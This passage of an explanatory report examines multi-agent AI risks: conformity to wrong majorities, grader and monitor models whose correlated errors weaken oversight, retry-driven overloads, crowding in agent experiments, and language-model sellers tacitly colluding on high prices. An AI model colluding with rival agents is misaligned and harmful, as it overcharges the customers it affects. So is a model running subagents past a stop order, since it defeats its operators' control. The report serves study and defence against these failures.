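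An assigned dissenter is less dependable. Zhu and colleagues added a participant who gave a different wrong answer from the majority's. This clearly reduced conformity in the two model families that conformed most, but had less effect in the other two. In Weng and colleagues' experiment, a single dissenter raised the conformity rate of one model, Qwen2-72B, from about 30% to 40%.

Whether agents follow a wrong majority also depends on who dissents. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 models questions to which a group of other agents had given the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time without group labels, and 16.7% of the time when labels placed the majority in the model's own group. Adding an agent with the correct answer made almost no difference if it belonged to the same group (16.4%), but raised the rate to 21.4% if it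 belonged to the other group. In one version, the labels were just "Group Blue" and "Group Green".

Soffer and colleagues had more success when they asked the models to reason step by step before answering. This halved conformity in the unlabelled groups, from 13.3% to 6.7%, and removed most of the effect of the labels.

When Weng and colleagues cut the earlier discussion from five rounds to one, the rate at which Llama3-70B followed a trusted group into error fell from 44% to 34%. Asking the model to double-check its answer brought the rate down to 23%, but the same request raised Qwen2-72B's rate from 31% to 45%. A company would have to test such a prompt on its own model before relying on it.

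### Models that check other models

Companies often use one model to grade or monitor another's work. If the checking model has the same blind spots as the agent, it gives less protection than its accuracy suggests. Suppose the pump company's ordering agent gets 50 of 1,000 orders wrong, and a checking agent catches 90% of the errors that testers plant. The company would expect five wrong orders to get through. But if 30 of the 50 errors come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, and it catches only 20% of those, it misses 24 of the 30 and two of the other 20. Its false-negative rate, the share of wrong orders it lets through, is then 52% instead of 10%. To find this out in advance, the company would have to test the checker on errors the ordering agent has actually made.

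Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used one model's answers as the key for grading others. The grader overrated models weaker than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The overrating was often larger for models from its own company.

Panels of graders have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another. The nine judges' votes counted for about as much as 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included sentences that people disagree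 about, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

Using more capable models as judges doesn't remove the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so their three votes were worth only 1.4 independent ones. The study could not establish why the errors were correlated, and the correlation stayed the same after adjusting for how hard the items were for weaker models.

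These studies tested graders on sentences and answers rather than monitors on dangerous actions. Ganesh and colleagues studied something closer to monitoring, using groups in which one agent wrote software and four others reviewed it for security, correctness and other qualities. The reviews reduced security flaws overall but made some kinds more common. In most of the groups, the reviewers were copies of one model with different instructions, so a flaw that the model overlooks can get past all four.

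### How far mixing models helps

Varying a single model is easy but does little to make its errors independent. Ganesh and colleagues found that rerunning a group with different random seeds changed superficial details of the results but not the shared failures. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judges, some of which were different configurations of the same model family. The correlation between errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, and the whole panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. It still outperformed every member, unlike the panels in Kohli's study.

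Mixing different models can produce large gains, but it doesn't reliably prevent shared mistakes. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), a mixed group of eight agents beat eight copies of the best single model by up to 14 percentage points on a set of logic questions. Ganesh and colleagues, however, found that mixed groups had the same failures as uniform ones, because models from different families often shared blind spots. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), the writing of mixed groups was no more varied than that of groups from one family, although this comparison included only three mixed runs.

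A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member, even when the agents err independently. If one agent is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right only 87% of the time, so the company would do better to rely on the first agent. This may be one reason the 15-model vote on Colombian law did worse than the best model.

Hossain and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off. The table shows their results on two sets of paired responses, RewardBench and PKU-SafeRLHF. The effective votes are for RewardBench.

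| Panel | Judges | Effective votes | Majority right, RewardBench | Majority right, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| These three and three Gemini models | 6 | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| All of the above | 11 | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

Adding the small models to the six leading ones doubled the effective votes on RewardBench, but the three-judge panel was slightly more accurate. The mixed panel did best on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the leading models had little advantage over the small ones. The best panels' scores differ by seven to ten items in each set, too few to settle which panel is better. Choosing leading models from different companies gave little extra independence, since their errors were about as correlated (0.42) as those of the three Gemini models (0.40).

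Every extra judge also adds a model call to each decision, and Kohli found that the first five of his nine judges provided 90% of the panel's effective votes. Mixing models can save money if the company gives the simpler work to smaller ones. In *Dr. MAS* (2026), replacing two of three agents with smaller models from another family cut costs by 42% and delays by 32% with almost no loss of performance. The experiment did not test whether the agents' errors became more independent.

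The pump company could test several models on a few hundred past orders with known answers and compare their mistakes. It should then choose a checker that is accurate on the orders its ordering agent gets wrong, whichever company built that checker. Some checks don't need a language model. A rule that holds any order exceeding twice the usual quantity would have stopped the order for 4,000 motors, even if every agent had misread the plan in the same way.

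## How do chains of automated calls overload shared systems?

When several agents check one another's work, they send more traffic to the services they share. If five agents each look up the price of a motor, the supplier's website receives five requests instead of one. Four extra requests are harmless, but agents work fast, start more agents and retry failed calls. Together they can slow a service for everyone, including customers who send few requests.

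### Why services slow down before they are full

Suppose the pump company compares prices on a parts marketplace that can answer 100 requests a second. Some requests will have to wait even when average traffic is below 100 a second, because requests arrive irregularly. Sometimes several arrive together and form a queue, and at other times the marketplace sits idle and can't save the unused capacity for later.

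In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random, each takes a random amount of time, and one server handles them in order. The average response time in seconds, including the wait, is then

average time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

where capacity and arrivals are both in requests per second.

| Requests per second | Average response time |
|---|---|
| 50 | 20 milliseconds |
| 80 | 50 milliseconds |
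| 95 | 200 milliseconds |
| 99 | 1 second |

When traffic rises from 80 to 99 requests a second, an increase of less than a quarter, the response time rises twentyfold. Above 100, the queue keeps growing. After one minute at 110 requests a second, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes about six seconds. If traffic then falls to 99, the service needs ten minutes to clear the queue, compared with 30 seconds if it falls to 80. Similar arithmetic applies to a manager with a queue of payments to approve.

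The model assumes that requests arrive independently, but agents' requests often don't. If many companies schedule their purchasing agents for 8 a.m., 3,000 requests might arrive in the same second, and the last would wait about 30 seconds. The problem wouldn't show up in the marketplace's hourly average, because 3,000 requests are less than 1% of what the marketplace can answer in an hour.

### How one request becomes 81

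Fan-out occurs when one request triggers several others. Suppose the pump company's orchestrator starts four subagents to compare prices. If each checks ten suppliers and makes three calls per supplier, one instruction produces 120 calls. Fan-out also makes the whole task more likely to be delayed. If 1% of calls are slow and the orchestrator must wait for all 120, the task has a 70% chance of being held up by at least one slow call.

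Retries can multiply the calls further. A price lookup might pass through four layers: the agent, the marketplace's gateway, its pricing program, and the software that reads the database. Suppose each layer tries up to three times before it reports a failure. If the database is down, the agent calls the gateway three times, the gateway makes nine calls to the pricing program, and the pricing program makes 27 to the database software. Although three tries is a sensible limit for each layer, the database receives 81 calls for one price, a total that nobody chose.

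Retries add almost no traffic while a service is healthy, so tests on a quiet day won't reveal the overload they can cause. If each try fails with probability f, a caller that tries up to three times makes 1 + f + f² calls on average. That is 1.01 calls when 1% of tries fail, 1.75 when half fail and 3 when all fail, so retries add the most traffic when the service is least able to handle it.

A language-model agent can add another layer of retries. When the software around it stops trying, the agent may read the error message and repeat the lookup in different words, or start a subagent to do so. The software's retry limit won't catch these attempts if each one counts as a new request.

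### Overload that outlasts its cause

Retries can keep a service overloaded after the original fault has gone. Engineers call this a metastable failure. Suppose the marketplace normally receives 60 new requests a second and can handle 100. Callers wait one second for an answer and try up to three times. A fault then cuts capacity to 40 requests a second for one minute. Within seconds, the wait exceeds one second, callers start retrying, and traffic climbs to 180 requests a second.

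After the minute ends, capacity returns to 100 requests a second, but traffic is still 180. The service works through its queue in order, so every answer arrives after the caller has stopped waiting. The callers treat these late answers as failures and keep retrying. The service handled 60 new requests a second before the fault, but now it cannot recover until operators discard the queue or new requests fall below about 33 a second, when three tries each would add up to less than 100.

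Something similar prolonged an outage at the cloud-computing company Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 19 and 20 October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the outage began with two copies of a program that updates the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. One copy was running unusually slowly. It checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it applied the plan, an even newer one had taken effect, and it overwrote that one. The other copy was deleting old plans and deleted this one too, which left the database without any addresses. People had to repair the damage because the automation could not.

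Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the fault. By then, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost many of its leases, the temporary registrations it needs before it can start new work on a server. It tried to renew them all at once, which took so long that renewals timed out before finishing and the system queued more attempts. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting machines, which cleared the queues, and by 5:28 a.m. the system had renewed every lease.

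The backlog then moved to the system that sends network settings to new machines. Because the settings arrived late, automatic health checks failed on machines that were working, and other software took those machines out of service. Engineers had to switch off part of this automation. AWS says the event ended at 2:20 p.m., almost 12 hours after the original fault was repaired.

The programs in AWS's account are conventional automation, not language-model agents, so the outage isn't evidence that agents cause such failures. It does show that two copies of a program can cause a fault together while each follows its own rules, and that automatic recovery can itself cause an overload. Agents could easily also act on an outdated check. If the pump company's ordering agent checks the stock at the start of a long task and orders at the end, another agent may have bought the motors in between.

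### When everyone chooses the same option

Agents can often choose among services, and each agent's choice affects how long the others wait. Economists study this as a congestion game, in which an option becomes worse as more participants choose it.

In an example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, drivers choose between a wide road that always takes one hour and a narrow road that takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it. The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, so everyone uses it and the average trip takes one hour. If half the drivers took each road, the average would be ¾ of an hour (½ × 1 + ½ × ½). But that split would not last, because any driver on the wide road could save half an hour by switching.

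The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding capacity can slow everyone down. Suppose two routes lead to a town, and each has one narrow stretch and one wide stretch like Pigou's. Drivers split evenly between the routes, and the trip takes an hour and a half. The town then builds a very short link that lets drivers use both narrow stretches and avoid both wide ones. Everyone takes the link, so each narrow stretch now takes an hour and the trip takes two. No driver can save time by switching routes alone, because the wide stretches also take an hour each. A company that gives all its agents a new shortcut between two busy services could slow them all down in the same way.

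In the El Farol problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe, people must also predict what others will do. Suppose 100 people each decide whether to go to a bar that is pleasant with up to 60 guests. If they all expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is crowded, and if they all expect a crowd, nobody goes. Any prediction that everyone shares therefore turns out wrong, which is a particular problem for agents that run on the same model and reason alike.

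### Language-model agents on two roads

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents, all running the same small GPT model, choose between two identical roads each day. A trip took 20 minutes plus up to 80 more, depending on the share of agents on the road, so trips took 60 minutes when the agents split evenly. Each agent knew its own recent travel times, and the researchers varied the message they all received.

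| Daily message | Average trip |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel time on both roads | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 minutes |
| The tip, plus a warning that many others may follow it | 95 minutes |

Without a message, almost every agent changed roads each day, so the crowd moved back and forth between the two roads. With the warning, about 96% of the agents stayed on one road and left the other nearly empty. Any of them could have cut its trip from 95 to 26 minutes by switching alone, but agents rarely switched, even over 100 rounds.

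Twelve groups of 20 people played the same game and averaged about 62 minutes, with or without the warning. Some habitually followed the tip and others avoided it. This may have kept the roads balanced, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

The effect was much weaker in some other models. The warning added only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the original GPT model reasoned before choosing, the average trip under the warning fell from 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But agents running a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded onto one road at the default reasoning setting even when they received only the tip. Every agent's prompt also included an instruction to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this second-guessing.

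Giving agents different messages worked better than giving them all the same one. In groups of 20, trips averaged 65 minutes when five agents received the tip and warning and the other 15 received travel times. Trips averaged 71 minutes when all agents received travel times and 95 minutes when all received the warning.

Ezaki and colleagues also put 15 agents and five people on the roads together. The people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80, because the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. Someone looking only at the group average of 71 minutes would not have seen that the agents, and anyone who had delegated a trip to them, were worse off.

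### Language-model agents on two servers

A second experiment is closer to the pump company's situation. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two simulated servers. Server A failed and then recovered, but the shared status report was two rounds old and still listed it as unavailable.

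The agents first had to discover that A was working. In one version of the test, GPT-6 Luna missed 61% of its deadlines. A short description of how A might recover, but not when, reduced this to 7%.

Once the agents knew about server A, most crowded onto it. In a final round with nine jobs left, A could complete six and server B two, and every agent saw a record of a successful request to A. In four of the five models, all or nearly all requests went to A, so the group finished about six jobs and left B idle. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and finished about five. If each agent had chosen A at random 74% of the time, the group would have finished 7.4 jobs on average, more than with any of the five models. Claude Haiku 5.5 agents all still chose A when told how many agents were competing.

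Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a number between 0 and 1 without saying how to use it. The table shows the average number of jobs finished, out of eight.

| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

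Sol chose A almost equally often with shared and with different numbers (160 and 158 of 216 choices), so the gain came from agents in the same group making different choices, not from a better average choice. Haiku and Luna practically ignored their numbers. When the researchers told each agent which server its number assigned it to, Haiku and Sol always followed the rule and finished about 7.5 jobs.

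Crowding did no harm when the agents had enough slack. With six jobs left instead of nine, or with one more round before the deadline, Haiku still sent every request to A and lost nothing. A company whose agents all behave alike can therefore run them for months and notice a problem only when demand rises.

### Do more capable agents share better?

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) tested small groups of agents on a version of the El Farol problem. When four agents competed for two places, larger models exceeded the capacity in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by tossing a coin, the group would have exceeded it in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in the agents' assigned personalities and in how the researchers added randomness, so the results don't establish that larger models are worse.

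The agents' personalities alone could greatly affect how often overload occurred. When three agents competed for one place, overload ranged from 25% of rounds for cautious agents to 89% for optimistic ones. But caution could also leave agents without a place for long periods. Across the experiments, about a quarter of the agents made few requests, and their longest spell without a place averaged 73.5 rounds. An alarm that goes off only when a service has too many requests would miss an agent that never gets served.

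Communication between agents may not solve the problem either. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), 20 agents could talk to one another and formed social groups. According to Mori and Johnson's summary, attendance hovered slightly above the bar's capacity.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, argues that the effect of sophistication depends on how much capacity there is per agent. In groups of seven, agents that used different models and learned from experience overloaded the resource more than the simplest agents did when it had room for fewer than about half of them. They overloaded it less when there was more room. But the language models were tiny and only predicted the next number in a sequence, which other software turned into a decision. The simplest agents were weighted coin tosses, with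 odds that Johnson had matched to the capacity, so their success under scarcity supports well-chosen randomness more than it supports simpler models.

The format of the data can determine whether agents move together. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) let agents on a circle move after reading the others' positions. At both positive interaction strengths, every group of GPT agents synchronized when positions were given as numbers, and none did when they were given as a histogram. Claude agents showed the reverse at the stronger setting.

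These experiments are all simulations with simple choices, and none measures the load that agents place on a real website. The results also vary with the model, the prompt and the spare capacity, so a company cannot apply the figures directly to its own system.

### The Flash Crash and the five-second pause

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. The staffs of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, investigated the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

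One trader's program for selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows a US share index, triggered the flash crash of May 6, 2010. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This rule works only if high volume means there are plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, who use programs to buy and sell very rapidly, were passing many of the same contracts back and forth. At one stage they traded about 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Their trading increased the volume, which raised the program's sales target even though few new buyers had arrived. The journalist Drum (2010) quotes the official finding that the price fell by more than 5% in four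 and a half minutes.

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and the price stabilised. The selling program kept running until 2:51, as FOW reports, but was now selling into a rising market. The market therefore recovered while the original trigger was still active, whereas at AWS the overload continued after engineers had removed the trigger.

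A single crash can't show how much of the recovery was due to the pause. *The Flash Crash*, an analysis of detailed trading records, found that the high-frequency programs traded much as they had on the three previous days and did not cause the crash. Agents' normal behaviour can likewise have a very different effect when conditions change. But these programs followed fixed trading rules, so the crash doesn't show whether language-model agents would have kept selling. An agent might notice that the price had collapsed and stop, or many similar agents might notice it at the same time and all sell.

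That June, the SEC approved rules requiring exchanges to halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports. Members of an official advisory committee thought the earlier five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

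### Controls and what they cost

The easiest control is to make callers wait before they retry. With exponential back-off, a caller waits one second after the first failure, two after the second, four after the third, and so on. This doesn't help much if 500 agents fail at the same moment, because they will all retry together one second later. If each agent instead waits a random time between zero and ten seconds, about 50 retry each second, but the average delay is five seconds.

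The software around the agent should choose the random delay, because the model may not randomize well, as the numbers from Haiku and Luna showed. Mori and Johnson also found that randomly reversing 15% of the agents' final decisions kept their choices more varied than relying on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how predictable its output is.

Back-off spreads retries out but doesn't necessarily reduce their number. A retry budget reduces it by limiting retries to a share of normal traffic. With a budget of 10%, the marketplace in the earlier example would have received 66 requests a second during the fault instead of 180, and would have cleared its queue in about 46 seconds once its capacity returned. But some requests that would have succeeded on another try will fail. Allowing only one of the four layers to retry would reduce the worst case from 81 calls to three, but the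 layers' owners would have to agree on which one retries.

A rate limit caps how many requests each customer may send in a given period. If the marketplace has 20 customers and allows each five requests a second, they can't exceed its capacity of 100 requests a second. But if only two are active, they can use only a tenth of it, however urgent their work. A limit that tightens as the queue grows wastes less capacity, and AWS plans to introduce one in part of its system. Limits also slowed the return to normal service during the outage. AWS began to relax them at 11:23 a.m., almost six hours after restoring the server leases, and some customers' requests were still being rejected until then.

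The company that runs the agents can also set limits. Reid and colleagues recommend capping how many subagents run at once, how often they make calls and how many resources they use. These caps also limit the damage if subagents keep running after someone has stopped the orchestrator.

A software circuit breaker temporarily blocks all calls to a service. For example, it might block them for 30 seconds once half of the recent ones have failed, then let a single test call through before normal traffic resumes. This gives the service time to recover, but it can also cut off a working service. At AWS, automatic checks wrongly removed healthy machines, which left the rest with more work. The company is now limiting how much capacity one of its load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, can remove in this way.

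Blocked agents may also send their requests to another service and overload it. In a version of the server experiment without any failure, all 16 Luna agents first chose server A, which had room for six. All ten that it rejected then moved to B, which had room for two. A company that uses circuit breakers should therefore also decide what its agents do while they wait, and limit their calls to alternative services.

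Congestion pricing charges callers for the delay they cause to others. In Pigou's example, a toll worth half an hour on the narrow road would lead half the drivers to take the wide one, and the average trip would fall to ¾ of an hour. But counting the toll, every driver would still lose the equivalent of one hour, so the drivers gain only if someone returns the money or spends it on them.

Services can also let agents bid for capacity. In the Kelly mechanism, each agent receives a share of the capacity in proportion to its bid. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026) uses this mechanism to test whether language-model agents coordinate or act selfishly. If three agents bid $10, $30 and $60 for 100 requests a second, they receive 10, 30 and 60, at a price of $1 each. If the last agent raises its bid to $160, the price doubles and the other two receive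 half as much. Agents that account for their own effect on the price can reduce the total benefit to as little as three-quarters of the best possible. Bidding also favours agents with large budgets. A small pump maker whose production line has stopped may need its price checks far more urgently than a large competitor but still receive a smaller share.

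## When do AI agents collude, and how can it be detected?

Prices and bids work well for buyers only if the agents setting them compete. The pump company relies on its motor suppliers to undercut one another, but the suppliers' agents would earn more if they all kept their prices high. They may end up doing this without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion.

### Why high prices can last without an agreement

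Suppose two suppliers sell identical motors that cost them $80 each. The pump company buys 100 motors a week from whichever supplier is cheaper, and will pay up to $100 a motor. If both charge $100, they split the orders and each makes a $1,000 profit a week. Either could charge $99.99, win every order and make almost $2,000 that week. But if the other supplier responds by charging $80 from then on, neither makes a profit in later weeks. The threat is credible because once one supplier charges $80, the other can't gain by charging anything else.

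Whether undercutting pays depends on how much a supplier values future profit. Let δ be the value today of one dollar of profit next week. Keeping the high price is then worth

1,000 + 1,000δ + 1,000δ² + … = 1,000 ÷ (1 − δ)

while undercutting brings in about 2,000 once. The high price can last if 1,000 ÷ (1 − δ) is at least 2,000, which means that δ must be at least ½. With n suppliers, each earns only 2,000 ÷ n a week from the high price but can still take the whole 2,000 by undercutting. The condition becomes

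δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

so five suppliers need a δ of at least 0.8, and ten need 0.9.

This condition is easy to meet. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a dollar next week is worth about 99.8 cents today, which is enough to satisfy the condition with 500 suppliers. A tacit cartel of 500 is still implausible, because the suppliers would all have to settle on the same price and notice every cut.

Collusion is harder to sustain when suppliers are slow to notice undercutting. If the second supplier takes four weeks to notice a lower price, the first earns the full profit for four weeks, and the threshold for δ with two suppliers rises from 0.5 to 0.84. Large, irregular orders also make collusion harder. If this week's order is ten times the usual size, a supplier that undercuts gains $10,000 at once and risks only $1,000 a week, so δ must be at least 0.91. A known end date can prevent collusion entirely.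 In the last week neither supplier fears punishment, so both undercut. They then have nothing to lose by undercutting the week before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week.

The same reasoning works for any shared price between $80 and $100, so it doesn't predict which price the suppliers will reach. Experiments are needed to show whether real pricing programs reach a high price at all.

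### Learning algorithms and petrol stations

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano and colleagues, 2020) simulated two sellers that set prices by Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation and updates it by trial and error. The sellers' products differed slightly, so the seller with the higher price still kept some customers. The competitive price in this market is the one at which neither seller could earn more by changing only its own price, and the monopoly price is the one a single owner of both sellers would choose.

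The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish price cuts. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) ran Q-learning sellers in the same game, and prices ended 73% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. When they forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut its own by 1.3 times as much in the next round, and the first seller lost money.

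Other learning algorithms usually don't collude, at least when products are identical. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard algorithms in every combination, and 25 of the 28 markets ended near the competitive price. Q-learning also needs very long training, and competitors can exploit it, so many economists doubted that it would cause trouble in real markets.

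The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which Assad and colleagues studied in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). Pricing algorithms raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted them, according to a summary in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026). If the algorithms were simply better at estimating demand, a station should have gained by adopting one alone. The pattern therefore suggests weaker competition, but margins alone don't show how the algorithms would have responded to a price cut.

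### Two language-model sellers

Language models can set prices without special training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents compete in the market that Calvano and colleagues used. In each of 300 rounds, an agent saw both sellers' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The agents couldn't exchange messages, and nothing in their instructions suggested avoiding competition. Each unit cost 1, the competitive price was 1.47, and the monopoly price was 1.92.

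The researchers tried two instructions, with 21 runs each. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The first included a reminder to do nothing that would undermine profitability, while the second included a note that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. With the second instruction, prices averaged 1.69, or 15% above the competitive level. With the first, prices were clearly higher, sometimes even above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents given the first instruction also said that lower prices sell more, so the wording probably changed what they focused on.

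Under a third instruction, to prefer earlier profits to later ones, prices stayed at about 1.69. The instruction didn't specify how much less later profits were worth, so the agents could follow it and still keep prices high. By the formula above, two sellers can do this even if they value next round's profit at half of today's.

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Erasing the original notes could itself have affected the price, but the opposite effects suggest that the sentences' content mattered.

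The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first instruction. Prices averaged 1.79, or 22% above the competitive level.

A seller can also tell its agent to compete. In simulations reported in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), agents told to maximise profit but avoid collusion charged an average price of 1.474, practically the competitive level. But sellers have little financial reason to add such an instruction. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), a procedure that rewrote prompts to increase profit made tacit collusion more stable, and the effect carried over to markets the agents had not seen before. A company could therefore strengthen collusion just by keeping the prompt that earns the most.

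### More sellers and unequal sellers

Collusion is easiest between two identical, patient agents. Keppo and colleagues tested how much collusion remains when sellers differ or their number grows. They used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, and set each agent's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit. The sellers in the table are patient language-model agents unless noted otherwise.

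| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two, one with less data on rivals' prices | 7% |
| Two, one with a smaller model | 21% |
| One agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

Most of the differences weakened collusion, as the theory predicts. A short-sighted seller has more reason to undercut its rival, and a seller that can't see its rival's prices can't reliably punish a price cut. A difference in model size had little effect, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Suppliers that use different models may therefore still collude.

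The fall from three sellers to five is steeper than the formula would predict, since the threshold rises only from 0.67 to 0.8. The larger groups probably failed because more agents had to agree on a price, which the formula leaves out. These results still give less reason to worry about markets with many sellers, but they are less reassuring for a buyer with two or three suppliers, particularly if all the suppliers use the same popular pricing tool.

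### What the agent can see

Bichler and colleagues found that two sellers' prices depend heavily on the information their agents receive. In one set-up, each agent chose a price every round and saw the full history, including the rival's prices. These agents kept prices high even when the products were identical, which meant the cheaper seller won every sale. When agents instead received a summary of past results and updated their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds, prices fell to near cost.

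The researchers then changed one feature at a time. Hiding the rival's price and summarising the history lowered prices the most. Having the agent assign probabilities to a range of prices, instead of choosing one, changed little. The researchers ran each version only five times, and results varied widely between runs, so the order of these effects is more reliable than their size.

One run from the same study shows that sellers can reach a high price with little coordination. An agent competed against a simple program that raised its price by one step after a round with a sale and lowered it by one step after a round without one. From the third round on, the agent charged the same price as the program. Customers split between the two sellers when their prices were equal, so the program made a sale every round and kept raising its price. By round 21, both had reached the highest price allowed.

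Companies also have reasons other than collusion to adopt such agents. The agents that worked from summaries earned 71% to 72% of the two sellers' combined profit when competing against four standard learning algorithms, mostly by undercutting them. Several companies could each adopt an agent to beat slower competitors, and their agents could later end up mainly facing one another.

### Auctions and divided markets

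Collusion can also hurt the seller in an auction. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. The higher bidder won and paid its own bid, so competition should have pushed bids up to the item's full value. When the instructions mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments, the agents often bid well below full value, and each earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per round. When the instructions mentioned that higher bids win more often, each earned only 0.6%. There were 12 runs with each instruction.

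*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) used agents as both buyers and sellers. The sellers ran on GPT-4.1, and in the basic version each could send one message per round to all the others. Another experiment included some seller groups that mixed GPT-4.1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and these were not always less prone to collude than single-model groups.

Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing the market. If one supplier sells only motors to the pump company and another sells only seals, each has a monopoly on its product. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to supply, and they divided the products between them. A buyer who looks only for matching prices would miss this, because each product has just one active seller.

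### Do high prices show collusion or bad pricing?

A high price can also be a mistake rather than a sign of collusion. Tran and Yu tested a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, that charged so far above the monopoly price that it earned only 13% of the competitive profit. It also ignored its rival's price cuts. Such an agent harms its own company as well as the customers.

Some other models reacted to numbers that should not have mattered. Tran and Yu multiplied all amounts by ten, as if the market had switched to another currency. A seller that understands the market would also multiply its prices by ten, but six of seven model configurations changed their prices relative to the competitive level. Their high prices probably came from a habit such as anchoring on numbers in the prompt.

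GPT-5.2, by contrast, matched a rival's price cuts. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Its profit was 27% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level in Tran and Yu's experiment, compared with 43% in the experiment by Fish and colleagues. Tran and Yu's sessions were shorter, and prices were still falling when two of them ended.

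The earlier experiments partly guarded against this objection. Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor. Keppo and colleagues' agents came within 5% of both the monopoly and the competitive price in one-round tests. An agent that passes these tests can price well in simple cases, but it may still misjudge how a rival will react over many rounds.

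Customers pay the higher price whatever the agent's reasoning, as Keppo and colleagues argue, but the remedy depends on the cause. A better model, or a new competitor with lower prices, may correct a pricing mistake. But if the existing sellers punish anyone who undercuts them, the new competitor may soon learn to charge the high price too.

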